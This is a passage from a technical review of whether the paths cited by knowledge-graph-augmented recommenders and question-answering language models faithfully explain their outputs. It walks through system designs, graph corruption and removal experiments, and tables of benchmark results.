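where *z* runs over the possible plans. The second factor is the chance that the model writes plan *z*, and the first is the chance that it then gives answer *a*. The formula adds up contributions from plans, which makes it look as though every answer passes through one. But the first factor also depends on the question itself and on everything in the model's weights. Nothing in the third step forces the answer to be an entity at the end of a retrieved path.

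For the Oscar question, the plan "winner, then worked with" retrieves both Corbet and Hooper. A plan is a single sequence of relations, so it can't filter the directors by nationality, and adding another hop would return a country instead of a director. RoG could start a second plan from the United States, but the language model would still have to find the names that appear in both lists. Either way, the language model determines whether the answer includes Hooper, and it can do so using facts memorized in training instead of the retrieved paths.

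One of Luo and colleagues' examples is a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. RoG retrieves two paths through the St. Louis Cardinals with the same relations, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. The model gives the expected answer, Busch Stadium, and cites the first path. That path can't explain why the model chose Busch Stadium, because the other path supports Roger Dean Stadium equally well. The choice probably came from the model's parametric knowledge.

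In another example, RoG first answers that the country containing the Northern District has a parliamentary system, then gives a path through Israel as the explanation. Language models generate text from left to right, so the written explanation did not affect the answer. The retrieved paths may have affected it, since they were in the model's input from the start.

Changing the paths changes the answers. On WebQSP, a benchmark of mostly one-hop and two-hop questions, RoG has an F1 of 70.8, on a scale to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong answers. The score falls to 49.7 with no paths and 35.2 with random ones, so bad paths cause errors the model would not otherwise make. On ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), which has longer questions, random paths were slightly better than none. *PathMind* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in a more recent system of this type,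 whose first answer was right for 89.5% of WebQSP questions with the paths it had selected and 35.6% with random ones. These results show that the paths matter across a whole benchmark. But RoG's score of 49.7 with no paths means that the model can answer many of the questions without them, and for those questions a correct answer next to a relevant path is weak evidence that the path was used.

### Decoding that can only follow the graph

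Constrained decoding keeps a model from inventing links in question answering much as it does in PEARLM's recommendations. In the version that Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, called GCR, a program first collects every path of up to two hops from the entities in the question. It stores them as text in a prefix tree, which records what can follow any given beginning. The model then writes a path one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of a path *w* with tokens *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on is

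P(*w* | *q*) = Π<sub>i</sub> P(*w*<sub>i</sub> | *q*, *w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>i−1</sub>) · C(*w*<sub>i</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub> … *w*<sub>i−1</sub>)

The factor C is 1 if some path in the tree begins this way and 0 if none does. After "Best Actor Oscar, winner", the model can continue with Adrien Brody or Colin Firth but not with Tom Hooper. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) applies the same idea one triple at a time. The model first chooses among the triples that contain the entity in the question, and each triple it picks adds new ones to the set it can choose from.

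GCR constrains the model only while it generates a path. The model then generates a candidate answer without constraint. It produces ten of these path-answer pairs, and a second, general-purpose model receives all ten and generates the final answer, also without constraint. GCR therefore guarantees only that the ten paths exist in the graph. The guarantee doesn't cover either model's answers, and the second model may reject all ten candidates.

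When Luo and colleagues removed that second model and used the first model's answers directly, the share of answers that were correct fell from 61.1% to 32.8% on CWQ, while the share of correct answers that the system found barely changed. So the second model rejects many wrong candidates that come with valid paths, and the paths don't show why it rejects them.

Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if it exists in the graph. GCR scores 100% by that standard because it is constrained to generate only such paths. Without the constraint, accuracy on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers still came with a real path. As with PEARLM, this suggests that the model didn't depend much on true links. On WebQSP, accuracy fell markedly without the constraint, so the paths seem to have helped more there, although the constraint also narrows the search, which could explain some of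 the difference.

In one example, the unconstrained model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. It wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct. The answer contradicts the path, so the model must have got it from somewhere else. With the constraint on, both the path and the answer give Mobile. This agreement doesn't show that the model read the answer off the path, because the same model had given the same answer after a false path.

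Another example shows that a valid path can fail to support the answer. Asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, GCR follows a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The triples are in the graph and the answer is right, but two people can have a child without being married, so the model either used information from outside the path or guessed.

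### Agents that walk the graph

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, have the language model direct the search itself. Their system begins by picking out the entities in the question, here the Best Actor Oscar, and then goes through rounds of four steps:

1. A program looks up every relation attached to the current entities, and the model keeps the three that look most useful.
2. The program looks up the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again keeps three.
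3. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question.
4. If they are, it writes an answer from them. If not, the next round extends the paths by one hop.

The search stops after three rounds. If the model still rates the paths as insufficient, it answers from parametric knowledge alone. With three paths and three rounds, one question takes up to 22 model calls.

The second step of the Oscar question is difficult because the graph contains 97 Best Actor winners, by Liu and colleagues' count. If the model keeps three, it can no longer reach any director who worked only with the other 94. It has to choose before it has seen who worked with whom. It may also be unable to read the names, because some entities in Freebase appear only as codes. Adrien Brody, for example, could appear as "m.0f4vbz". If one of the three actors leads to Hooper, the model then has to decide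 whether he is American. Think-on-Graph leaves such conditions to the model's parametric knowledge, so the model can wrongly keep him. The path from the Oscar through Colin Firth would accurately record how the model reached Hooper but not why it accepted him.

Sun and colleagues present the mixture of graph and memory as a strength. They give the example of a question about Australia's majority party. The graph has no "majority party" relation, so a formal query fails. The agent instead finds the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), recalls which party Albanese belongs to and answers correctly. This is a sensible way to answer, but a path explanation made from the retrieved triple would omit the step that produced the party's name. Adding a party triple to the path afterwards would wrongly imply that the agent had retrieved the party from the graph.

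Researchers can put a lower limit on how often answers come from outside the retrieved triples. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, tested several systems on GTSQA, a set of questions whose required triples are known. Every system used GPT-5-mini to write the final answer. One of them, SubgraphRAG, scores all the triples in a large neighbourhood at once and passes on the best 200, rather than following paths.

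| System | Questions answered correctly | Retrieved triples included a correct answer | Required triples retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with no graph | 31.4% | – | – |
| Think-on-Graph | 53.0% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| GCR | 56.6% | 47.1% | 40.7% |
| RoG | 67.5% | 72.9% | 54.7% |
| SubgraphRAG | 78.2% | 85.3% | 79.1% |

Think-on-Graph answered 53.0% of the questions correctly but retrieved a correct answer for only 36.1%. It therefore gave a correct answer that wasn't in its retrieved triples for at least 16.9% of all questions, or about a third of those it answered correctly. For GCR, which the testers could run only with paths of up to two hops, this happened on at least 9% of questions. The same subtraction gives no lower limit for RoG or SubgraphRAG, though their language model could also have answered without using the retrieved triples.

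SubgraphRAG is the most accurate system in the table, but it offers the least as an explanation. Only 1.3% of the triples it retrieves are required. The language model has to find these among the rest, and the retriever has no record of which triples the model used.

Liu and colleagues designed their agent, CCoR, to avoid both the pruning and the reliance on memory. Its model chooses only relations, not actors. The actors stay a variable in the query, so all 97 winners are kept. At each step the model keeps the three most promising relations, and the program stores the alternatives so it can return to them. Once the chain "winner, then worked with" reaches directors, the program runs it as a query and gets a list of candidates. The model restates the rest of the question as "Among all directors, who is from America?" and builds a second chain from the directors to their nationality. The program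 then runs both chains as a single query, which keeps Corbet and removes Hooper.

CCoR logs each use of its two fallbacks. If it can't build the second chain, the language model removes the candidates it classifies as not fitting. If it can't build the first, the model answers without the graph. Liu and colleagues use this log to score how well the answers are grounded, and the log can also help decide what to tell a user. When both chains ran as a query, CCoR can truthfully show the path from the Oscar to Brody to Corbet to the United States. After the first fallback, the path as far as Corbet explains why he was a candidate, but the triple about his nationality would be post hoc, even if it is true and in the graph. After the second fallback, any path would be post hoc.

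Running the condition as a query also improves accuracy. On CWQ, where 2,266 of the 3,520 test questions include a condition of this kind, CCoR got 67.0% right with GPT-4.1-mini as its model, compared with 60.3% when that model filtered the candidates from memory instead. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the question is which of Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". Think-on-Graph made 32 calls to its model, fell back on the model's memory and answered "University of Washington", which is not a team. CCoR found eight candidate teams, ran the fight song condition as a query and returned the Washington Huskies football team after six calls.

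As with any executed query, the finished chain doesn't show why the model wrote it. In CCoR, the model can also reject a chain as illogical and try another. It could do so because the results don't match what it learned in training, in which case its training would have influenced a path that looks like a pure lookup.

### Answers written from summaries

In Microsoft's GraphRAG system, the language model that writes the answer receives no paths. Edge, Trinh and colleagues built the system for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" (*From Local to Global*, 2024). No chain of triples answers a question like that, and the system uses the graph mainly to sort the material.

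Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. During extraction, a language model also writes a short description of each entity and relationship. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities (groups of closely connected entities) and divides those into smaller communities. The language model summarizes every community. For the smallest communities, it uses the descriptions of entities and relationships, starting with the best-connected ones and stopping when its input is full. For larger communities, it may have to use the summaries of smaller communities instead.

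When a question arrives, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It shuffles the community summaries at random and divides them into chunks.
2. The language model writes a partial answer from each chunk separately and rates how helpful that answer is, from 0 to 100.
3. The system drops the answers rated 0 and sorts the rest by rating.
4. It adds them to a new input, best first, until there is no more room, and the model writes the final answer from these.

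Suppose someone puts the Oscar question to a GraphRAG system built from film journalism. One chunk might include a summary that mentions Brody's Oscar, and another a summary that mentions his work with Corbet. The model writes a partial answer from each chunk separately, and the final step has to combine them. Alternatively, a single summary might describe Corbet as an American director whose leading man won an Oscar. The final answer could then repeat this without any step that went from the award to the actor to the director.

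The extracted graph may well contain a path from the Oscar to Corbet that a program could find and display. But the triples on that path influenced the answer only through summaries that the model wrote before it had the question, and those summaries had limited space for many other facts as well. A faithful explanation would have to trace the final answer back through the partial answers and community summaries to the descriptions used to write those summaries. This would produce a branching record of texts rather than a single path. Because of the shuffling, that record could also differ from one run to the next.

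### Learning from the shortest path

RoG and GCR have to learn which paths to write, but Cattaneo and colleagues point out that older question sets don't record all the triples needed to get from each question to its answer. Designers therefore look up the shortest paths in the graph between the entity in the question and the known answer, and train the model to produce those. RoG's training treats all the shortest paths as equally good. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also use shortest paths as a stand-in for the paths they call reliable in *Reliable Reasoning Path*.

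When a model is trained on the shortest path from the question's entity to the known answer, the training paths themselves are post hoc. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The right path has three hops, from Gregory to his child St. Vrtanes, to Vrtanes's child St. Husik, and then to Husik's status, "saint". But Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path goes from him to "saint" in one hop. A model trained on that path learns to look up the status of whoever the question names, and will be wrong whenever a saint's grandchild is not a saint.

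If such a model answers "saint" and displays the one-hop path, the explanation could be entirely faithful, because the model did look up Gregory's own status. The path is still a bad reason for the answer, and an attentive reader would notice. A bad reason is harder to notice when the relation looks relevant. If a graph lists the United States as both Corbet's nationality and his place of birth, both links are one hop long, and training rewards the model equally for using either to check that he is American.

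To find out how often the shortest path is the wrong one, Cattaneo and colleagues built GTSQA in the opposite direction, from the path to the question. They take a random piece of Wikidata, a large public graph, and have GPT-4.1 write a question about it together with the answer, the triples needed and a formal query. A program runs the query and discards the question if the results don't contain the answer and the listed triples. Only 10–25% of the candidates make it into the final set, which has 32,099 questions. For the 1,622 test questions they also checked that GPT-4o-mini answers correctly, twice in a row, when it receives the required triples. They then compared those triples with the ones on the shortest paths:

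| Hops needed | Required triples that lie on a shortest path | Shortest-path triples that are required | Triples on the shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 90% | 53% | 19.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 30% | 46.3 |
| 4 | 28% | 13% | 100.4 |

For one-hop questions, the shortest path is a good proxy for the triples the question needs. For four-hop questions, the shortest paths together contain about a hundred triples but miss nearly three-quarters of the four that the question needs. Shortcuts like Gregory's explain part of the mismatch. The rest comes from parallel paths, because the number of equally short paths between two entities grows quickly with the distance between them.

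Some of these other routes are harmless. One question asks for the country of the administrative region that includes the Dutch village of Nieuw-Weerdinge. The intended path goes through the municipality of Emmen, but the village also has a direct link to the Netherlands, which gives the same answer. The table therefore somewhat overstates the problem. To test whether the mismatch affected answers, Cattaneo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini all the triples on the shortest paths instead of the required ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the number of hops grew, although it could answer all of these questions from the required triples.

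WebQSP is a poor test of this because few of its questions need more than two hops. Replacing PathMind's selected paths with shortest paths lowered accuracy there only from 89.5% to 85.4%.

Cattaneo and colleagues trained three retrieval systems twice, once on shortest paths and once on the triples each question required. Training on the required triples raised the share of correct answers from 64.2% to 67.5% for RoG, from 75.1% to 78.2% for SubgraphRAG and from 45.3% to 51.8% for an older path retriever called SR. RoG retrieved about 71% of the correct answer entities under either kind of training, but the share of its retrieved triples that the question required rose from 10% to 24%. A benchmark that checks only answers would have shown RoG's gain of about three points but not the larger change in its evidence.

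## Tests that corrupt or remove the whole graph

A system's design shows where a path could have affected the output, but only an experiment can show whether it did. The bluntest experiment makes every fact in the graph false. Suppose the explanation for recommending *Blade Runner* to Ana is that Ridley Scott directed it. If that explanation is right, the recommender should do much worse with a graph that swaps the film with Scott's birthplace, so that he directed South Shields and was born in *Blade Runner*. If it does just as well, the director path looks like a poor account of its choices.

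The result also depends on whether the tester corrupts the graph before or after training. If the model trains on the true graph and the tester corrupts it afterwards, the model can't adapt, so a steady score suggests that it wasn't using the content of the facts. If the model trains on the corrupted graph, it can learn to ignore the facts and rely on other data, such as records of who watched what. A steady score then shows only that the model didn't need the true facts to reach that score, and a copy trained on the true graph might still have used them.

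### False facts after training

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), Raman, Chan and colleagues trained each model on the true graph, froze its parameters, altered every triple in the graph and measured the model's performance again.

Two of the models, RN and MHGRN, answer multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA using ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge with triples such as (child, at location, classroom). They combine a language model's encoding of the question with an embedding of the paths between the question's concepts and those of each answer. The other two, KGCN and RippleNet, recommend music from Last.FM and films from MovieLens-20M, using embeddings built from the facts around each item. All four use attention to weight each path or neighbour, and designers present the largest weights as an explanation.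 To make the graph more useful to the recommenders, Raman and colleagues gave them only 20% of the Last.FM training data and 40% of the MovieLens data.

They corrupted the graphs in five ways, which would do the following to Ana's film graph:

- **Swapped relations.** Two random triples exchange relations, which could produce (Ridley Scott, born in, *Blade Runner*).
- **Worst-fitting relations.** A scoring program picks the relation least likely to hold between the two entities, such as (Ridley Scott, has genre, *Blade Runner*).
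- **Rewiring.** The triple gets a new tail entity that had no link to the head, as in (Ridley Scott, directed, science fiction).
- **Deletion.** Only ten triples remain in the whole graph.
- **Learned replacement.** A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses among badly fitting relations and earns a reward when the model keeps performing well.

The question-answering scores below are percentages of correct answers. The recommendation scores are AUC, the chance that the model ranks an item the user chose above one the user didn't, where 50 is the same as guessing.

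| Model and dataset | No graph | True graph | Swapped | Worst-fitting | Rewired | Deleted | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN, CommonsenseQA | 53.41 | 56.87 | 53.42 | 53.42 | 53.42 | 52.21 | 55.21 |
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 53.41 | 57.21 | 53.42 | 52.22 | 52.22 | 51.00 | 55.52 |
| RN, OpenBookQA | 62.00 | 66.80 | 67.00 | 66.80 | 66.60 | 66.80 | 67.30 |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 62.00 | 68.00 | 67.30 | 67.60 | 67.00 | 67.60 | 67.70 |
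| KGCN, Last.FM | 50.75 | 55.99 | 55.98 | 55.98 | 55.98 | 50.96 | 56.04 |
| RippleNet, Last.FM | 50.75 | 56.23 | 56.23 | 56.22 | 53.74 | 45.98 | 56.28 |
| KGCN, MovieLens-20M | 91.30 | 96.62 | 96.62 | 96.50 | 96.24 | 90.36 | 96.53 |
| RippleNet, MovieLens-20M | 91.30 | 97.46 | 97.46 | 97.45 | 93.42 | 90.22 | 97.25 |

The result is clearest for recommenders. RippleNet's AUC on MovieLens is 97.46 whether the relations are true or swapped. Some swaps change nothing because two random triples may already have the same relation, but replacing relations with the worst-fitting ones also has little effect. An explanation that mentions "directed" or "starred in" therefore names a relation that these models barely used.

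Which entities the triples connect matters more, at least for RippleNet. Rewiring removed about two-thirds of its advantage over the no-graph model on MovieLens and nearly half on Last.FM, but barely affected KGCN. When Raman and colleagues gave every entity a random set of neighbours, KGCN still scored 96.21 on MovieLens, while RippleNet fell to 92.11. They suggest that RippleNet is more sensitive because it takes account of the direction of each link. So a RippleNet path might correctly report that a link between two items mattered even if the relation it names is irrelevant, whereas for KGCN it is doubtful that even the link mattered.

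Deletion appears to do the most damage, but its results are the hardest to interpret. KGCN does well with random neighbours and badly with almost none, which suggests that it needs some neighbours but no particular ones. On Last.FM, deletion lowered RippleNet's score to 45.98, below both the no-graph model and random guessing. The frozen model probably malfunctions because a nearly empty graph is so unlike its training data. Losing useful facts can't explain a score below that of a model that never had them.

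### What the question-answering results add

On CommonsenseQA, the ordinary corruptions lowered performance, as expected if path explanations are faithful. Swapping relations throughout the graph reduced MHGRN's score from 57.21% to 53.42%, almost exactly its score without a graph. Replacing only 60% of the relations with the worst-fitting ones had the same effect.

With the learned replacement, MHGRN scored 55.52%, preserving more than half of the graph's benefit. Yet the scoring program gave the resulting triples an average plausibility of only 0.31, compared with 0.94 for the originals. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the graph in a human-like way, which seems right, since such a graph would give a person little help. But this doesn't show that the models ignore relations. The learned replacement did about three points better than the worst-fitting relations although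 both changed only the relations, so MHGRN must have been responding to them. The learning program was rewarded for finding relations that kept the answers right, and it may have found labels that are useful to the model but meaningless to people.

On OpenBookQA, MHGRN gets 68.00% with the true graph, 67.60% with ten triples left and 62.00% with no graph. Ten triples can't account for a gain of more than five points across a whole test. Raman and colleagues also replaced the graph's entire embedding with zeros, and MHGRN still got 66.40%. Most of its advantage over the no-graph model must therefore come from something other than the facts, perhaps from how the language model trained alongside the graph module. Some of it may be chance, because scores on this dataset vary a lot between training runs. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reports an accuracy of 64.80% on OpenBookQA,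 with a spread of 2.37 points, for a larger language model without a graph.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, zeros lowered MHGRN to 53.99%, close to its score without a graph. So MHGRN seems to depend on the graph for CommonsenseQA but hardly at all for the other dataset, even though the source of facts is the same. If explanations have the same format on both datasets, readers can't tell from the format whether the model depends on the graph.

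### How people rated the paths

Raman and colleagues also had three people judge whether the models' paths were readable and relevant to the question and answer, with scores from 0 to 1. They sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly from the two test sets and took the path with the most attention for each answer choice.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readable | CommonsenseQA, relevant | OpenBookQA, readable | OpenBookQA, relevant |
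|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Learned replacement | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Even the paths from the true graph did badly. One of the better ones, for a question about someone who didn't want to print his cards because he wanted them to be more personal, linked "print" to "handwritten" through "antonym". The corrupted version linked them through "not desires". On CommonsenseQA, the corrupted paths were about as readable as the originals and slightly more relevant. Raman and colleagues point out that the dataset's questions were built from ConceptNet, so almost any part of that graph may overlap with them.

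These scores need a good deal of caution. The raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.19, where 1 is full agreement). They also rated a path for every answer choice, and most choices are wrong, so many paths led to answers that nobody should find convincing. The ratings measure plausibility, and the corruption tests are better evidence of faithfulness.

### Training on false or missing facts

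In *KG4RecEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten recommenders, including KGAT, CFKG, KGCN and RippleNet, on four datasets. They trained each recommender on the altered graph, so it could adapt to the changes. They mostly didn't search again for the best training settings. Doing so for four of the recommenders on two datasets changed scores by only 1.5% on average.

Their main measure of accuracy is MRR, the average of one divided by the rank of the first item the user actually liked. If that item comes second in Ana's list, she contributes 0.5. They then define the graph's contribution, KGER, as

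KGER = (*M*<sub>true</sub> − *M*<sub>altered</sub>) / (Δ · *M*<sub>true</sub>)

where *M* is the MRR with each graph and Δ is the share of facts that the tester has removed or falsified. A recommender called KGRec has an MRR of 0.672 on MovieLens-1M with the true graph and 0.363 without its facts. Everything is gone, so Δ is 1 and KGER is (0.672 − 0.363) / 0.672, or about 0.46. A negative value means that the recommender did better without the true facts.

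Zhang and colleagues removed the graph in two ways. In one, they replaced it with the viewing or buying record rewritten as triples, and in the other, they kept only a meaningless link from each item to itself. The true graph beat both replacements in 17 of the 40 combinations of recommender and dataset. On Amazon-Books, it did so for only two of the ten recommenders. In the most extreme case, CFKG's MRR on Last.FM rose from 0.558 to 0.790 when the listening record replaced the graph.

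That replacement does more than remove the graph, because it also gives the recommender a second copy of its most useful data. The self-links are a cleaner test of removal, and their results are more favorable to the graph. The true graph beat them in 28 of the 40 combinations, tied in two and lost in ten. The typical benefit was only about 1% of MRR, so the conclusion that removing the graph "does not necessarily decrease" accuracy is fair. But the graph usually helped a little, and it helped a few recommenders a lot.

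We can compare deletion with distortion to find out whether those recommenders needed true facts or whether any facts would do. To distort a triple, Zhang and colleagues replaced its head, relation and tail with random ones. The table gives the percentage loss in MRR when all the facts were false and when all were missing. A minus sign means MRR improved.

| Recommender | MovieLens-1M, false / missing | Amazon-Books, false / missing | Book-Crossing, false / missing | Last.FM, false / missing |
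|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGRec | 4.4 / 46.2 | 3.9 / 8.5 | 6.8 / 24.2 | 11.4 / 19.4 |
| KGIN | 3.3 / 12.9 | 5.4 / 1.7 | 10.2 / 8.8 | 7.0 / −6.0 |
| RippleNet | 1.6 / 6.3 | 7.7 / 3.4 | 5.6 / −0.5 | 1.0 / −2.6 |
| CFKG | 0.2 / 0.0 | 13.0 / 4.2 | −0.5 / −0.5 | 6.8 / 2.3 |
| KTUP | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.1 / −0.9 | −0.2 / 0.9 | 1.0 / −4.2 |

KGRec appears to depend on its graph more than any other recommender, and Zhang and colleagues credit its attention mechanism with filtering out useless facts. But on MovieLens-1M, its MRR fell by only 4.4% when the graph was made entirely of random triples, by 4% when half the facts were deleted, and by about 7% when three-quarters were deleted. It collapsed only when the whole graph was removed. As with KGCN in the frozen tests, the model's performance seems to depend more on having links than on whether they are true. Someone who ran only the removal test would have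 concluded that KGRec's explanations rest on facts essential to its recommendations.

CFKG shows the opposite pattern on Amazon-Books, where false facts hurt it three times as much as missing ones. False facts should not affect a model that ignores their content, so the content probably had some influence here. Random triples might also have disturbed CFKG's embeddings generally, because it learns from facts and purchases in a single graph.

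Retraining may explain why RippleNet looks more tolerant here than in the earlier tests. The frozen RippleNet lost much of the graph's benefit when the links changed. The version trained on random triples lost 1.6% of its MRR on MovieLens-1M, compared with 6.3% with no triples. The datasets and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but this is what we would expect if the model learns to compensate for a bad graph.

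The effects also tend to be smallest where users have the longest histories. MovieLens-1M has about 95 interactions per user, while the other three datasets have 4 to 12. When every fact was false, none of the ten recommenders lost more than 5% on MovieLens-1M, while across all four datasets the loss exceeded 5% in 11 of 40 cases.

Designers often recommend knowledge graphs for new users, who have little history to learn from. To simulate such users, Zhang and colleagues kept only one, three or five interactions in the training data for some users who had more than 25. The graph mattered more for these users on Amazon-Books, where CFKG lost about 25% of its MRR when each had three interactions and every fact was false. On Book-Crossing, the same treatment improved RippleNet's MRR by 7.3%. The Last.FM results are too unstable to use. In one, falsifying a quarter of the facts nearly tripled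 KGCN's MRR. The dataset has only 1,872 users with about 11 interactions each, so very few could have had the more than 25 interactions that the test required.

### Counting links instead of following paths

If a model reasons along paths, a model that can't follow them should do worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built such a model to test this in *GNN Is a Counter?*. They started from the graph neural networks that performed best on CommonsenseQA at the time. These networks update each concept's embedding using its neighbours' embeddings over several rounds, much as KGAT does for films.

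They first used a pruning method that retrains a network while pushing unneeded parameters towards zero. Three networks, including MHGRN and QA-GNN, lost no accuracy when almost all of their initial concept embeddings were pruned. The parts that encode the type of each link were harder to prune.

Their replacement, Graph Soft Counter, gives each link a single number between 0 and 1. The number depends on the relation and on whether each end is a question concept, an answer concept, another concept or the question as a whole. The program adds these numbers over two rounds to get one graph score per answer, then adds the language model's score. Its graph module has about 3,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's.

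| System on CommonsenseQA, all with the same language model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 68.69% |
| MHGRN | 71.11% |
| QA-GNN | 73.41% |
| Simple tally of each type of link | 74.13% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.48% |

The soft counter was also more accurate than QA-GNN on OpenBookQA, at 70.33% against 67.80%. It did best on CommonsenseQA when its graph contained only concepts mentioned in the question or the answer. Adding up to 256 concepts gave it more possible routes between them but slightly lowered its accuracy.

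This makes one of QA-GNN's published explanations look doubtful. Yasunaga and colleagues trace the largest attention weights from "crab" in a question, through "sea" and "ocean", to "salt water" in the answer. But the counter matches QA-GNN's accuracy without embeddings that would distinguish "sea" from another concept, and with a graph that leaves out "sea" and "ocean" unless the question or answer mentions them.

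That doesn't prove that QA-GNN was only counting, since two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. As evidence that the counter behaves much like the other graph networks, Wang and colleagues point out that its correct answers overlap most with those of QA-GNN, followed by MHGRN. But the systems rank in the same order by accuracy, and we would expect more accurate systems to share more correct answers anyway.

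Yasunaga and colleagues have some evidence that QA-GNN does more than count. On questions containing a negation, it improved on the language model by 4.6 points, about as much as on questions in general, while MHGRN improved by only 0.6. When they cut the connections between the question and the graph, most of QA-GNN's gain on negated questions disappeared. So combining the question with the graph helps on these questions, but the results don't show whether it helps through the chain of concepts that the attention weights pick out.

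The counter's success also fits the earlier MHGRN results on CommonsenseQA, where changing the relations removed the graph's benefit. Both suggest that link types carry information. A faithful explanation for the counter would report how many links of each type connect the question to the answer, and how much weight each type gets, rather than a path from one concept to the next.

### The same language model with and without a graph

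Language models that read retrieved paths depend more visibly on the graph. *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (Guo, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared GraphRAG systems, including RoG, with the same Llama 2 model answering alone. Measured by each answer's F1 score, the graph improved the answer in 45.64% of cases and made it worse in 16.89%, while both versions failed in 9.03%.

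So the retrieved facts influenced the answers, including some that would have been better without them. When the graph makes an answer worse, a path explanation may still be faithful, because the model plausibly relied on that path.

Even the unaided model had been trained on Freebase, the graph behind both benchmarks, and on the benchmarks' training questions, so some of the same facts may already have been in its weights. On WebQSP, Guo and colleagues report that it gave a correct answer for 66.15% of questions, and for 84.17% after they discarded every answer in which it wasn't fully confident. Discarding answers can't create correct ones, so the second figure must exclude questions left with no answer. The model therefore rarely needed a path for questions it answered with full confidence.

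Guo and colleagues also gave RoG 30 extra paths per question, written by a GPT model and full of false or irrelevant facts. Its F1 fell only from 70.75 to 68.81 on WebQSP and from 54.95 to 53.72 on ComplexWebQuestions. In the tests described earlier, replacing the real paths with random ones halved RoG's F1 on WebQSP. In this test the real paths stayed in the input, and the model could mostly pick them out.

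### Why steady accuracy isn't the whole story

Treating this tolerance as robustness is a good defence of RoG's path explanations, because the model still had true paths to choose from. Real graphs contain errors, especially when language models extract them from text, and a good system should still work with a few false triples. Raman and colleagues also see a practical benefit when nobody can clean the graph. The defence is much weaker when every triple has changed, because a model can't prefer true facts when almost none are left. Some alterations correct existing mistakes, as Raman and colleagues found in ConceptNet, but hardly enough to explain why RippleNet's score stayed at 97.46.

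A more serious problem is that an average can stay the same while the individual outputs change. A model that gets 57 of 100 questions right both before and after the corruption may have got different questions right each time. Retraining alone can also change which questions a model gets right. Wang and colleagues found that the correct answers from two runs of the same counter overlapped by only 69%. A tester who retrains the model would therefore need to compare any changes with those between two runs on the true graph.

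Frozen models avoid that complication, and it would be simple to count how many of their answers change. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) reports such a count for a language model with a graph. It compares the effects of removing single nodes, single edges and short sub-paths on 128 medical exam questions. Removing sub-paths changed the answer most often for 57 questions, removing nodes for 41 and removing edges for 30. Raman and colleagues report only averages. RippleNet's score stayed the same to two decimal places, which suggests that few individual rankings moved, since changes in both directions would have to cancel almost perfectly. MHGRN's scores on OpenBookQA moved by up to a point, so many answers could have changed and largely cancelled out in the average.

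For KGCN and RippleNet, relation names had almost no influence on performance, so an explanation built around those names is unlikely to be faithful. Links can still matter a great deal, so it would be too broad to conclude that these systems don't use their graphs. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026), a study of attacks on GraphRAG, found that cutting the triples that bridge parts of a graph hurt answers more than deleting the same number at random. For KGRec, whether links existed mattered more than whether they were true. None of these tests can show whether the particular path Ana saw is faithful, because that would require removing that path alone.

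These tests also cover few of the systems designed around paths. Raman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested recommenders that blend facts into embeddings, so their results don't necessarily extend to PGPR, which follows a path through the graph to an item, or PEARLM, which generates the path and the item together. If PGPR's embeddings are frozen, corrupting the graph could change which films reach the shortlist but not the scores that rank them. In question answering, researchers have begun to test current language models with corrupted graphs. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces OKGQA-P, a benchmark with deliberate errors in the graph's meaning and structure. Its questions are open-ended, so a tester has to judge a whole passage rather than check one answer.

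## Tests that remove the cited path or evidence

Corrupting every edge can show that a system depends on its graph, but a user who sees three facts wants to know about those three. The direct test is to take out the cited facts, leave the rest of the graph alone and see what happens. For a question-answering system, the full procedure goes like this:

1. Run the system on the whole graph and record the answer and the facts it cites.
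2. Remove the cited facts and run it again.
3. Restore them, remove an equal number of other facts at random, and run it again.
4. Keep only the cited facts and run it again.
5. Compare the answers.

Removing the cited facts tests whether they were necessary, and keeping only those facts tests whether they were sufficient. Removing random facts serves as a control, because the system may lose some answers whichever facts are removed. *ProvenAI* (2026) applies the same idea to whole documents and labels each cited document by its influence on the answer.

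### An agent that visits twelve entities and cites two

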